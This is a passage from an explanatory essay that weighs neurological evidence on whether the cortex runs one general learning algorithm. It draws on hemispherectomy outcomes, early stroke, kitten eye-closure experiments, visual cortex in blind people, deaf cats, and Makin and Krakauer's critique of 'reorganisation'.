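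A protomap is compatible with a common algorithm. In Jeff Hawkins's version, genes determine the connections, and chemical gradients are a simple way for them to do so. If one molecule becomes scarcer from front to back, its concentration at each cell indicates roughly how far back the cell lies, and a second gradient from side to side provides the other coordinate. But the same gradients could also switch on different learning rules in different places, and the experiments on barrels and marker genes don't distinguish between these possibilities.

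Experiments on mice show that the size of a cortical area matters. In 2007 Axel Leingärtner, O'Leary and colleagues changed the level of a gene-controlling protein called EMX2 in the developing mouse cortex, which altered the size of the areas for touch and movement. Mice did badly on tests of touch and co-ordination when these areas were too small, and could also do worse than normal when they were too large. Evolution had adjusted these areas to fit the size of the thalamus, brainstem and spinal cord they work with, so the extra cortex did not always bring the benefit that a general learning algorithm might have been expected to get from it.

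## Children who grow up with half a brain or early brain damage

Early brain damage tests the common-algorithm claim by taking cortex away, whereas the operation on newborn ferrets gave a piece of cortex new input. If every area runs the same general-purpose algorithm, the surviving cortex should be able to learn much of what the lost cortex would have learned. To treat some severe forms of epilepsy in children, surgeons remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere, the left or right half of the cortex with the fibres beneath it. Sutskever cited the recovery of these children, many of whom go on to walk, talk and attend school.

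### Removing or disconnecting a hemisphere

In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove most or all of one hemisphere. Many now prefer a hemispherotomy, which leaves the tissue and its blood supply in place but cuts its connections. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the surgeon first cuts the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the hemispheres. The surgeon then cuts the fibres that link the diseased cortex to the thalamus, brainstem and spinal cord. In the two boys who were scanned, the isolated hemisphere stayed alive and kept organised patterns of activity, although it could no longer receive signals from the senses or control the body.

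"Half a brain" overstates the loss. Both operations spare the brainstem and the cerebellum. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, so the child loses less than a tenth of the total. But the child loses half of the cortex, the part of the brain that the argument is about.

Surgeons consider the operation when drugs have failed and the seizures come mainly from one side. One cause is Rasmussen's encephalitis, a rare inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere, usually after some years of normal development. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis* (Ronne, Khoshnood and Santoro, 2026) describes a boy who was having more than 25 seizures a day at diagnosis. Another cause is cortical dysplasia, in which part of the cortex forms abnormally before birth. Most other cases result from strokes or malformed blood vessels.

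Patients range from infants to adults. The four children in *Hemispherotomy in Infants with Hemimegalencephaly* each had one overgrown hemisphere, and the youngest had surgery at two months. The 33 patients in *Clinical outcomes of hemispherectomy for epilepsy in childhood and adolescence* (2003) were between four months and 17 years old, with a median age of just over four years. Operating early is risky. *Peri-Insular Hemispherotomy*, a systematic review, cites a study of 14 infants who had surgery before their first birthday. Eleven became free of disabling seizures, but four needed a shunt to drain fluid from the brain and one died.

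### How the children develop

Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, tested patients from Johns Hopkins Hospital an average of 5.4 years after surgery. The results depended heavily on what had caused the epilepsy:

| Cause | Patients | Average age at surgery | Seizure-free | Average IQ at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's encephalitis | 37 | 9.2 years | 73% | 73 |
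| Cortical dysplasia | 27 | 4.6 years | 44% | 37 |
| Strokes and blood-vessel disorders | 7 | 6.8 years | 100% | 78 |

The average IQ in the general population is 100, and only about 2% of people score below 70, so most of these patients had a substantial disability. The operation usually changed their IQ little. Pulsifer's team had scores from before and after surgery for 53 patients. The score changed by less than 15 points in 34 of them, fell by at least 15 in 11, and rose by at least 15 in eight.

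By the time of surgery, the diseased hemisphere had probably contributed little, and its seizures had been disrupting the healthy one. The scores before and after surgery therefore compare a brain with one harmful hemisphere to the same brain without it. Neither score measures what the child could have done with two healthy hemispheres, so their stability isn't evidence that half a cortex works as well as a whole one, although people sometimes take it that way.

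A larger and more recent study, *Determinants of Functional Outcome after Pediatric Hemispherotomy* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2024), found similar results. It followed 455 children from five epilepsy centres for an average of about five years. At the last check, 75% were free of seizures, 77% could walk unaided and 68% could speak. Outcomes depended heavily on the condition of the remaining hemisphere. Among children whose scans showed abnormalities there too, only 30 of 69 could speak.

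Outcomes vary widely. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports that six patients, 26% of the group, were too cognitively impaired to take part in ordinary social life, while two others had completed university. The two boys Blauwblomme's team scanned had lost the use of their right hemispheres at ages two and 14. The younger attended an ordinary nursery school and was bilingual, and the older attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages.

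Even patients who do well usually have lasting losses. A patient without a right hemisphere normally cannot see anything to the left of where they are looking, with either eye, and is weak on the left side of the body, especially in the hand. Only 8% of the children in Ramantani's series could deliberately grasp something with the affected hand. The operation did not cause all of this loss, because almost all patients already lack useful function in that hand before surgery, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Seizure freedom is the best single predictor of functional outcome*.

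Wiring explains much of the difference between walking and grasping. The brainstem and spinal cord control much of walking, and the remaining hemisphere has some influence over both legs. Fine finger movements depend more on direct fibres from the opposite hemisphere. Newborns have many direct fibres from each hemisphere to both hands, but most of those to the hand on the same side normally withdraw during the first two years. Early damage to one hemisphere can allow the other to keep them. Rasmussen's encephalitis usually begins after these fibres have gone, which may be why none of the 61 children with the disease in Ramantani's analysis could grasp with the affected hand. The remaining motor cortex might be able to learn to control that hand but lack an adequate connection to it.

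The best-known success is a man who had his left hemisphere removed at five and a half to stop his seizures. Aaron Smith and Oscar Sugar described him in a 1975 paper in *Neurology*, "Development of above normal language and intelligence 21 years after left hemispherectomy". As an adult he completed university and scored above average on tests of language and intelligence. His case proves that a right hemisphere can support excellent language without the left, but it is exceptional compared with Pulsifer's averages. It also doesn't show that a five-year-old can do without a *healthy* left hemisphere, because his epilepsy could have shifted language towards the right hemisphere long before the operation.

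### Words and faces in a single hemisphere

In most adults, an area on the underside of the left hemisphere responds strongly to written words, while face recognition relies somewhat more on a similar area on the right. *With Childhood Hemispherectomy, One Hemisphere Can Support—But Is Suboptimal for—Word and Face Recognition* (Granovetter, Robert and colleagues, 2022) tested both abilities in 40 people who had lost the use of one hemisphere in childhood. Participants saw two words or two faces in quick succession and judged whether they were the same. The patients averaged just over 80% correct, significantly worse than people with two hemispheres, and their accuracy did not depend on which hemisphere remained.

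The researchers told Pitt Med's *Overheard* that if the hemispheres were preprogrammed, children without a left hemisphere might never learn to read and those without a right hemisphere might never learn to recognise faces. The result is strong evidence against such a rigid division. It is weaker evidence that a single hemisphere performs well, because guessing alone would score 50%. Someone who knew the answer on 60% of trials and guessed on the rest would score 80%.

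Reading is an especially useful test of general learning. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution cannot have built an area for it in either hemisphere. Any child who learns to read must use cortex that evolved for something else, and these children used whichever hemisphere they had. However, the visual areas in both hemispheres evolved to recognise small, detailed shapes, so they need to adapt much less for reading than an area like the motor cortex would.

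The right hemisphere also contributes to reading in adults with two hemispheres. *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions in posterior cerebral artery stroke* found that, as a group, patients with damage on the left had more trouble with words. But of the six patients who had trouble only with words, three had damage confined to the right, although their problems were milder than those of patients with left-sided damage. A child who learns to read with the right hemisphere may therefore be strengthening an ability that the hemisphere normally has in a weaker form.

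Removing less tissue produces a different pattern. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* describes patients who lost part of the visual cortex on one side in childhood. As a group, they had trouble recognising faces and objects but not words. The study's explanation is that people normally recognise faces and objects with both hemispheres but words mainly with one, so one intact hemisphere is enough for words. This explanation fits better for patients who kept their left side than for those who kept their right, because word recognition usually relies on the left hemisphere. Patients who had left-sided surgery did perform worse overall than their comparison group.

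Scans of the remaining hemisphere show little sign of a new layout. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had undergone hemispherectomy between the ages of three months and 11 years. They measured functional connectivity, or how closely activity in two regions rises and falls together. Regions that normally form a network, such as those for vision or attention, were as closely linked as in people with two hemispheres, but links between different networks were stronger than usual. *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection* (Maallo, Granovetter and colleagues, 2020) also reports familiar networks in nine children, two of whom had undergone hemispherectomy. Positive correlations were largely normal, but activity in one network fell more often than usual as activity in another rose. Maallo's team suggests that functions might be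 competing for the remaining cortex.

Most of these networks normally have a part in each hemisphere, so patients may have kept the part in their remaining hemisphere. Connectivity studies also tend to select people who are doing well. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* (2025) enrolled 34 people who had undergone hemispherotomy and excluded nine who could not complete the scans. The six adults in Kliemann's study are therefore unlikely to represent the average patient.

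### Language after a stroke at birth

A stroke around the time of birth is in some ways a cleaner test than epilepsy surgery. It happens before the child has learned any words, and it can destroy the areas that normally handle language without years of seizures in the rest of the brain.

"Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke" (Elissa Newport and colleagues, 2022) reports on a small group of teenagers and young adults who had a stroke in the left hemisphere around the time of birth. It compares them with their healthy siblings, who had similar genes and grew up in the same homes. The two groups were equally good at understanding sentences and at recognising emotion in a speaker's voice. The right hemisphere normally handles vocal emotion, and in almost all the stroke participants it handled both tasks. They processed sentences in the frontal and temporal regions that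 mirror the usual language areas on the left.

The participants did worse than their siblings on some tasks that did not involve language. One explanation is what neurologists call the crowding effect. If the right hemisphere also has to handle language, it may have less cortex for other things, such as judging spatial relationships. Crowding would be a problem for the idea that the brain has plenty of unused capacity, but it is compatible with a common algorithm, since a general learner with half as much cortex would presumably learn less.

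Other research raises doubts about whether the right hemisphere can handle grammar as well as the left. In 1976 Maureen Dennis and Harry Whitaker compared three children who had lost one hemisphere in infancy. The two with only a right hemisphere had more trouble with complex sentences, such as passives, than the child with only a left. Dorothy Bishop objected in 1983 that the comparison didn't establish an abnormal deficit, because many healthy children of that age also struggle with passives. Newport's study is more persuasive, at least for the everyday comprehension she tested, because it used a larger group and compared them with their siblings.

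The mirror-image region is well placed to take over language because the two hemispheres grow from nearly the same genetic instructions, so it has similar neighbours and connections. It lies close to auditory cortex, which receives signals from both ears, and has links to frontal areas that help control the mouth. A region at the top of the head would need new long-distance fibres to do the same job. A general learning algorithm alone doesn't explain why language settles in the mirror-image region, because on the simplest version of the idea, any spare patch of cortex could take over language.

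The mirror-image region is also already involved in language in early childhood. In 2020 Olumide Olulade, Newport and colleagues scanned 14 adults and 39 healthy children aged four to 13 while they listened to sentences. The youngest children used both hemispheres, and activity in the right-hemisphere regions declined with age. So after a stroke on the left, the right hemisphere may simply keep a role in language that normally shrinks as children grow up.

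Greta Tuckute, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues studied a woman who had grown up without her left temporal lobe, probably because of an early stroke. She had an advanced education and, according to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, spoke English and Russian. Her left frontal lobe was intact, including the area that normally supports language. If that area had a built-in language program, one might expect it to respond to sentences anyway. Tuckute's team found no such response, although the left frontal lobe did respond to demanding tasks that did not involve language. Her language network was in the frontal and temporal lobes of the right hemisphere. This suggests that the frontal language area acquires its function from the temporal areas it connects to, as defenders of a common algorithm would expect. However, this is only one case, and a built-in program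 that needs input from the temporal lobe would have produced the same result.

### Whether earlier damage is easier to recover from

Adults who suffer similar damage usually do much worse. A large stroke in the left hemisphere often causes lasting aphasia, the loss of some or all of the ability to produce or understand language. In 1966 Smith described a right-handed man of 47 who had lost his entire left hemisphere because of a tumour. He could understand some speech, swear and sing familiar songs, but he had great difficulty saying what he wanted to. In 2001 Elizabeth Bates and colleagues compared adults and children more systematically, using recorded conversations. Adults with damage on the left had far more trouble with language than adults with damage on the right, but the side made no clear difference to the language of five- to eight-year-olds whose brains had been damaged around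 birth.

*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* cites a finding that hemispherectomy is as safe and effective after age 18 as in early childhood. This doesn't show that an adult's right hemisphere can take over language, because adult candidates have often had epilepsy for many years, and doctors can choose patients whose language no longer depends on the diseased side.

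In the 1930s and 1940s, Margaret Kennard found that young monkeys often recovered movement better than adults after damage to the motor cortex. Later writers turned this into the "Kennard principle", the rule that earlier damage is less harmful. The rule fits language fairly well but fails for overall intelligence. Vicki Anderson and colleagues (2009) assessed 164 children who had localised brain damage from different stages, ranging from before birth to after the age of ten. Those injured before the age of two had serious problems in all areas tested, while those injured later performed closer to normal.

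Early damage can also prevent a person from learning things that someone whose brain was damaged in adulthood would already know. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both behaved irresponsibly and had trouble keeping jobs and friends, much like people who suffer such damage as adults. But those people can usually still explain social and moral rules, even when they fail to follow them. The two young adults reasoned about moral problems at the level of children, apparently because they had never learned the rules properly.

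In epilepsy surgery, the effects of age are hard to separate from those of the disease. The dysplasia patients in Pulsifer's series had surgery almost five years earlier than the Rasmussen's patients and had half the IQ afterwards. The early operation is an unlikely cause, since their cortex had been abnormal since before birth. *Characterizing Cognitive and Neuropsychological Outcomes Following Pediatric Hemispherectomy* found that age at surgery did not predict later cognitive diagnoses, though patients who had surgery on the left side were more likely to have aphasia. In Ramantani's analysis, children who were older at surgery were more likely to speak, but those who had had epilepsy for longer were less likely to. A child who falls ill at seven and has surgery at eight has both advantages, because they have already learned to talk and have had only a year of seizures.

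Among Pulsifer's patients with Rasmussen's encephalitis, those who had left-sided surgery understood fewer words than those who had right-sided surgery, scoring 66 against 89 on a scale where 100 is average. The side of surgery made no significant difference in the dysplasia group. This would make sense if language can develop equally well in either hemisphere after damage before birth but has begun to depend on the left by the age of six. However, many dysplasia patients scored so low that a difference between the hemispheres would have been hard to detect. The gap in the Rasmussen's group also existed before surgery, so the disease had already impaired language by then.

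The earliest cases are people born without the cortex of one hemisphere. *Hemihydranencephaly* (Pavone, Nigro and colleagues, 2013) collects nine cases of a condition in which fluid fills the space where most of one hemisphere should be, probably because an artery became blocked before birth. One man, who learned of his condition from a scan at 36, lacked a left hemisphere but had normal intelligence and no sign of aphasia. A boy whom Pavone's group followed had an IQ of 72 at 12 and could hold a conversation, while another patient was severely disabled. So people don't always recover well, even when the damage happens before birth. We also can't tell from nine published cases how often people do well, because doctors are more likely to write up a surprising success.

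The clearest example of a change that only very early loss makes possible is one hemisphere taking over the whole visual field. Elul and Levin (2024), in *The Role of Population Receptive Field Sizes in Higher-Order Visual Dysfunction*, describe a patient whose left hemisphere was surgically disconnected at the age of three. The remaining primary visual cortex still represented only its usual half of the visual field. By contrast, some people born with a non-working hemisphere have both halves mapped in the working one. In 2009 Lars Muckli and colleagues described one such person, a ten-year-old girl who could see to both sides. Fibres from her eye that should have crossed to the missing right hemisphere had grown into the left instead. One hemisphere's visual cortex can therefore handle the whole field if the fibres reach it while the brain is forming, but by the age of three, surgery comes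 too late for them to change course.

### What the recovery is evidence for

Children may recover because the surviving cortex runs a general algorithm and learns whatever the child needs. Or the other hemisphere may already have the ability, even in a healthy brain, and damage brings it out. A third possibility is that disease forced the function to move before surgery, so the operation removed tissue that no longer performed it.

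Studying healthy animals can rule out earlier disease as the cause of the brain's reorganization. Burke, Kupers and Ptito (2012), in *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys*, removed the left hemisphere from eight infant vervet monkeys and two adults, none of which had a neurological disorder. A year later, they tested whether three of the infant group would look towards food on the side that should have been blind. These monkeys looked 53% of the time when the food was 15 degrees from the centre and 16% of the time when it was at 45 degrees. The monkeys that had surgery as adults never did. Since no disease had caused visual functions to move to the other hemisphere before surgery, the younger brains must have adapted afterwards.

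The results for movement were more mixed. Both groups dragged the affected hand in about 90% of arm movements. But the adult group could walk upright along a horizontal bar. For two years, the infant group hung underneath it and usually fell off before the end. The adults had presumably learned to balance on bars before they lost a hemisphere. Burke's team attributes much of the monkeys' recovery to structures below the cortex, so even the improvement in vision may be weak evidence of what the cortex can learn.

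For language, the most informative patients are those who could speak before they became ill. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarises a Paris study of six children who had surgery on the dominant left hemisphere between the ages of four and eight, after an average of only 1.2 years of epilepsy. Their verbal comprehension took between three and eight years to return to normal. If language had already moved to the right hemisphere before surgery, recovery should have been much quicker. The children remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences.

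Lucie Hertz-Pannier and colleagues followed one such transfer with brain scans. At six, a boy with Rasmussen's encephalitis used mainly his left hemisphere for a language task. Surgeons disconnected that hemisphere when he was nine, and he lost most of his language. He recovered comprehension fairly quickly and speech more slowly and incompletely. At ten, language tasks activated regions on the right that mirrored those he had used on the left. A shift of language to the right hemisphere before surgery may explain why many other patients lose so little, but it cannot fully explain this boy's recovery.

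The two remaining explanations, a general algorithm and latent capacity, are harder to tell apart. Makin and Krakauer favour latent capacity and cite an experiment in which researchers induced a small stroke in mice to destroy the cortical patch for one whisker. Neurons in the neighbouring patches did not switch to that whisker. Some had already responded to it before the stroke, and their responses grew stronger only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mice to rely on it. An apparent takeover can therefore be an existing response that has grown stronger. But these mice had already developed normally, so the result is a poor guide to what an infant's cortex can do.

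Recovery after the loss of one hemisphere is weaker evidence for a general algorithm than it first appears. A person who loses a kidney can live a normal life because the other one takes over, but this doesn't show that kidney tissue could learn to do the liver's job. Similarly, if evolution had produced a specialised language area with a copy in each hemisphere, language would recover in the mirror-image region just as it does. The same genes could build both copies, as they do both kidneys, so the second would add almost nothing to the length of the genetic instructions. This explanation is therefore compatible with the short-description claim but doesn't need a common algorithm.

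The kidney comparison is limited because the right hemisphere has no stored copy of English or Russian and has to learn the language. Both hemispheres must therefore start with an ability to learn, though this could be a special ability to learn language or a general one that happens to have suitable connections.

Children who have lost the same region on both sides provide a better test, because neither hemisphere has an intact copy. In 2000 Martha Farah and colleagues described a 16-year-old who had caught meningitis at one day old, which damaged the visual areas on the underside of both hemispheres. He had the rest of his cortex and 16 years to learn, but he was still severely impaired at recognising faces and had milder trouble with objects. One of the two young adults with early prefrontal damage also had it on both sides, and no other part of her cortex had made up for it.

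These are individual cases, and illness or injury may have harmed more of the brain than scans could show. But they fit the idea that recovery usually depends on a matching region in the other hemisphere. Defenders of a common algorithm can again argue that missing connections explain the poor recovery, since no other region receives the detailed visual signals needed to learn faces or has the prefrontal cortex's links to the rest of the brain. This explanation is plausible, because hand function and the visual field also depend heavily on surviving fibres.

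## Cortex that has lost its usual input

Hemispherectomy removes cortex but leaves the eyes, ears and limbs in place. In blindness, deafness and amputation, the cortex is undamaged, but one area's usual signals stop or never arrive. If that area has a general learning algorithm, it should learn from whatever other signals reach it.

### Kittens with one eye closed

In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eye of newborn kittens just before it would have opened, and kept it closed for up to several months. After they reopened it, the kittens saw very poorly with that eye, although the eye was healthy. About four-fifths of the neurons in a normal cat's V1 respond to both eyes, but in these kittens nearly all responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Closing one eye of an adult cat made little difference.

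In 1970, Hubel and Wiesel found that kittens become vulnerable to the closure of one eye at about the start of their fourth week. In the fourth and fifth weeks, closing one eye for three or four days shifted the responses of many neurons towards the other eye. The vulnerability declined after six to eight weeks of age and disappeared by about the end of the third month. In adult cats, closing one eye for more than a year had no detectable effect.

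*Anatomical and Functional Impacts of Congenital Bilateral Visual Deprivation*, a 2024 review, notes that closing one eye early in life harms that eye's vision more than closing both, so disuse alone doesn't explain the damage. The usual explanation is that connections compete. A neuron strengthens the ones that are active when it fires, but the total strength of all its connections is limited.

A toy calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose a neuron starts with equal connections to both eyes. In each round of learning, a connection grows by 10% multiplied by its eye's activity, and the neuron then scales both connections back so that their total stays the same. If the open eye's activity is 1 and the closed eye's is 0.2, the ratio between the two connections changes in every round by a factor of:

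1.10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 1.078

After 50 rounds, the open eye's connection is about 44 times as strong as the closed eye's, which has only 2% of the total. With both eyes closed, both connections grow by 2% a round before scaling, so each keeps half of the total.

Inhibition helps to start the critical period. In 1998 Takao Hensch and colleagues studied mice that lacked one of the enzymes that make GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Closing one eye at the usual age hardly changed V1 in these mice unless the researchers also gave them a drug that strengthens inhibition. Later in development, dense nets of protein and sugar form around some inhibitory neurons and seem to stabilise existing connections. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved these nets in adult rats, and closing one eye then shifted V1's responses towards the open eye, as it does in young animals. Animals raised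 in the dark stay vulnerable for longer, so experience also affects the timing.

Adult cortex therefore keeps at least some ability to change in this way, but the brain limits it. A defender of a common algorithm can treat the critical period as a local setting that controls how fast an area learns and when its learning slows. Engineers do something similar when they lower the learning rate of an artificial neural network as training goes on.

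Makin and Krakauer object to the common textbook description of the kittens, in which one eye takes over the other's cortex. They argue that most of the neurons already received signals from both eyes, so the open eye's existing input grew stronger. They also cite research that followed individual neurons in mice and found that their responses shifted towards the open eye, then back after the other eye reopened. The kittens can tell us only a limited amount about a general algorithm because V1 processed the same kind of signal throughout. The experiment reveals a learning rule but doesn't show how many different things that rule can learn.

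### Braille, speech and arithmetic in the visual cortex

People born blind provide a better test, because their visual cortex never receives a useful signal from either eye. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues used positron emission tomography to track blood flow in people's brains as they read Braille. V1 and neighbouring visual areas became more active in people who had been blind from early life, but less active in sighted people who were telling shapes apart by touch. Touch that required no discrimination didn't activate these areas in either group.

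*Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites this result to support the view that the neocortex is a blank slate at birth. The scans can't establish that much, because activity in an area doesn't show that the area helps the person read.

In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues tested whether the visual cortex helps blind people read Braille. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head briefly disrupts the cortex beneath it. In people who had been blind from an early age, stimulating the visual cortex doubled the number of errors they made reading Braille, compared with pulses directed into the air. It didn't impair sighted people identifying raised letters by touch. Roy Hamilton and colleagues reported similar evidence from a rare case in 2000. A woman blind from birth could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged her visual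 cortex on both sides, although her sense of touch seemed otherwise normal.

Braille involves language as well as touch, and the visual cortex of blind people also responds to speech. In 2011 Marina Bedny and colleagues scanned people born blind while they listened to recordings. Parts of their visual cortex responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words or to nonsense sentences with ordinary grammar. The usual language areas respond in much the same way. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that responses are also stronger when a sentence's grammar is more complex, and that blind people with stronger responses do better on tests of grammar.

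Numerical tasks produce a similar pattern. Kanjlia (2020), in *Précis of Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking*, compares blind and sighted people to study how far genes and experience each shape the cortex. In one comparison, people listened to pairs of equations or pairs of sentences and judged whether the two were equivalent. In people born blind, one part of the visual cortex was more active for equations than for sentences, and its activity increased as the equations got harder.

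Bedny's *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017) uses such findings to argue that, at birth, a patch of human cortex is capable of taking on a wide range of unrelated mental functions. The information it receives during development then determines which one it gets. Bedny borrowed the word "pluripotent" from biology, where it describes stem cells that can turn into many kinds of tissue. Her view is very close to what the common-algorithm claim predicts.

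How much these changes depend on early blindness is less clear than some summaries suggest. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroplasticity*, large-scale changes of this kind occur only in people who lack a sense from birth. Xiao's team describes stronger or more specialised responses to speech and mathematics in people born blind than in those who lost their sight as adults. But the team also describes a region on the underside of the visual cortex that can respond to the identity of a speaker's voice even in people who became blind later.

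### Deaf cats

Experimenters can test more directly what an area does by cooling it. They place a loop of fine tubing on a small patch of an animal's cortex and pump chilled liquid through the tubing, which silences the neurons until they warm up.

In 2010 Stephen Lomber and colleagues used this method on three cats that were born deaf and three that could hear. The deaf cats were better at locating lights far out to the side and at detecting slow movement, but not at the other visual tasks. Cooling one auditory area removed the first advantage, and cooling another removed the second. In both cases the deaf cats became about as good as hearing cats, not worse. In 2011 Alex Meredith and colleagues tested three cats that had lost their hearing eight days after birth. These cats had no visual advantage, but they had come to depend on an auditory area for locating lights. Makin and Krakauer's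 review gives the results of both experiments:

| Area cooled | Effect on vision in hearing cats | Effect on vision in deaf cats |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior auditory field, which helps to locate sounds | None | Lost their advantage at locating lights far to the side |
| Dorsal zone of auditory cortex, which also helps with spatial hearing | None | Lost their advantage at detecting movement |
| Auditory field of the anterior ectosylvian sulcus, which helps to locate sounds | None | Almost stopped locating lights on the opposite side |
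| A1 | None | None |
| A visual area involved in detecting objects | Stopped locating lights on the opposite side | Stopped locating lights on the opposite side |

The auditory areas that became important for vision in the deaf cats normally do a related job in hearing. For example, an area that normally helps a cat turn towards a sound helped the deaf cats turn towards a light. A1 made no measurable contribution to their vision, unlike the A1 of the rewired ferrets, which received signals from the eyes through the thalamus. The deaf cats also still needed their ordinary visual areas, so auditory cortex hadn't replaced visual cortex.

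These areas also kept their ability to process sound after deafness. When researchers gave deaf adult cats cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve electrically, neurons in the dorsal zone responded to the signals much as they did in hearing cats. Some neurons also responded to light, but far fewer than responded to the implant.

### Makin and Krakauer's case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer think that neuroscientists have misread nearly all of this evidence. They accept that brains change and that people recover, but they deny that a cortical area ever acquires a fundamentally different function, which is what they think "reorganisation" ought to mean. They apply the same three conditions that they applied to the ferrets: a new input (or, in the motor cortex, a new output), a computation that the area doesn't perform in a typical brain, and behaviour that relies on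 both. They examined ten well-known lines of research, including stroke recovery and tool use, and concluded that none convincingly met all three.

Makin and Krakauer propose instead that the cortex uses latent capacity, which it had before the input was lost. Many areas receive weak signals from other senses or other parts of the body, but the main input normally masks them. When that input disappears, inhibition falls and neurons become more sensitive, which unmasks the weaker signals. Practice then strengthens the useful ones. Areas beyond the primary sensory cortex can often process information from more than one sense, so they can continue the same computation when one is lost. Young brains strengthen such connections more readily, but Makin and Krakauer argue that even an infant's cortex cannot take on just any function, and that the function of each area is largely fixed at birth.

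Many findings from blind people fit this account. An area called MT responds to visual movement in sighted people and to moving sounds or touches in blind people. Another area responds to images of bodies in sighted people and to the feel of a model hand in blind people. On the underside of the visual cortex, categories of sound produce activity patterns in blind people that resemble those pictures produce in sighted people. Researchers can also detect some of this information about sounds in sighted people's visual cortex. In sighted adults who have learned to read Braille by touch, reading it activates a visual area that normally responds to written words.

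The basic layout of the visual cortex also survives without vision. Xiao and colleagues describe scans of people whose eyes never developed. Activity in V1 was still linked to activity in the next two visual areas, and the links followed the usual map of the visual field, which visual experience can't have created in these people.

These results count against the idea that experience alone organises the cortex, but they are weaker evidence that each area has its own algorithm. An area's outgoing connections can also keep its function stable. Suppose one area sends signals to the structures that turn a cat's head. A general learning algorithm in that area would be useful mainly for working out where to turn, whether its input came from the ears or the eyes. The area would seem to have a built-in program for locating things, although only its connections were built in. Jeff Hawkins's version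 of the common-algorithm theory, in which genes determine the connections, would therefore predict many of the same findings.

Makin and Krakauer's most striking example is of children blind from birth, some as old as 12, who had dense cataracts surgically removed from both eyes. The children could see something immediately and even experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look different in length. Makin and Krakauer argue that if hearing or touch had taken over the visual cortex, restoring vision should have achieved little, at least until the takeover had reversed.

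The speed of the effect suggests that these children didn't have to learn to see from scratch. But cataracts usually let through some light, so the children's visual cortex may have had years of blurred input. Makin and Krakauer respond to this objection by pointing to an experiment in which fish developed working visual circuits without any neural activity during development, though fish have no neocortex. The children's two eyes may also have kept more of their connections than a single deprived eye would, because they competed on equal terms.

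The children's vision is also far from normal, as they usually continue to see less detail than other people and some abilities take time to develop. In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested five newly sighted children and teenagers, who could tell objects apart by sight or by touch. At first, they did little better than chance at recognising by sight an object they had just felt. Those the researchers could retest improved greatly within days or weeks, without special training. The visual cortex had evidently remained available for vision, but some abilities it normally supports still depended on experience.

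Makin and Krakauer also question the idea that blind people have a better sense of touch because they have more cortex for it. In one study, sighted people caught up with blind people at a touch task after up to four days of practice. In another, three people born without eyes had unusually sensitive fingers, but the maps of their fingers in the primary somatosensory cortex were no different from those of sighted people. Practice may explain much of the advantage often credited to spare visual cortex.

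### Whether visual cortex can learn language

Language and number are much harder to explain as a visual function with a new source of input. Hearing, touch and sight can all indicate where an object is or how it is moving, but nothing V1 is known to do for vision resembles working out who did what to whom in a sentence. Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but reply that stronger existing inputs can't by themselves explain why one part of the visual cortex responds to grammar and another to the difficulty of an equation.

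A harder task demands more attention, which could increase activity throughout the visual cortex without changing its function. Makin and Krakauer say that experiments on complex tasks leave many such explanations open. But attention alone would not easily explain why language, number and impulse control activate partly different regions. Activity in blind people's visual cortex might instead reflect signals from the areas at the front of the brain that normally handle these tasks. It could then vary with grammar and difficulty, as activity in those frontal areas does, without helping to produce the answer.

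Disrupting the visual cortex is a better way to rule out an echo. In 2004 Amir Amedi and colleagues found that TMS over the back of the head made blind people worse at producing a suitable verb for a noun they heard. Makin and Krakauer reply that the effects of TMS can spread to other parts of the brain. They are also suspicious of Cohen's result, because stimulating the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than stimulating the area for the reading hand did. That would be strange if the visual cortex only helped to feel the dots, but less so if it helped to recognise letters and words. The woman who could no longer read Braille after her strokes had damage to the visual cortex itself, which is good evidence that the area was useful for reading, though not that it processed grammar.

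The response to language in blind people's visual cortex could be new, or it could build on signals that sighted people also receive there. *Spoken language processing activates the primary visual cortex* (2023) reports that V1 in sighted people responds more to comprehensible speech than to speech played backwards. The response was similar for concrete and abstract words, so mental images are unlikely to explain it. This supports Makin and Krakauer, because it suggests that V1 receives some language-related signals in everyone. But it doesn't show that V1 analyses sentences in sighted people, and a blind person's V1 might learn to do more with these signals.

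Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, studied how visual areas are connected early in life by comparing brain scans of 475 infants, most only a few weeks old, with scans of 50 sighted adults and 30 adults born blind. In sighted adults, activity in the visual areas beyond V1 rose and fell more closely with activity in the areas for hearing, touch and movement than with activity in the prefrontal cortex. In blind adults the pattern was reversed, and the infants resembled the blind adults. For V1, the infants' results fell between those of the two adult groups.

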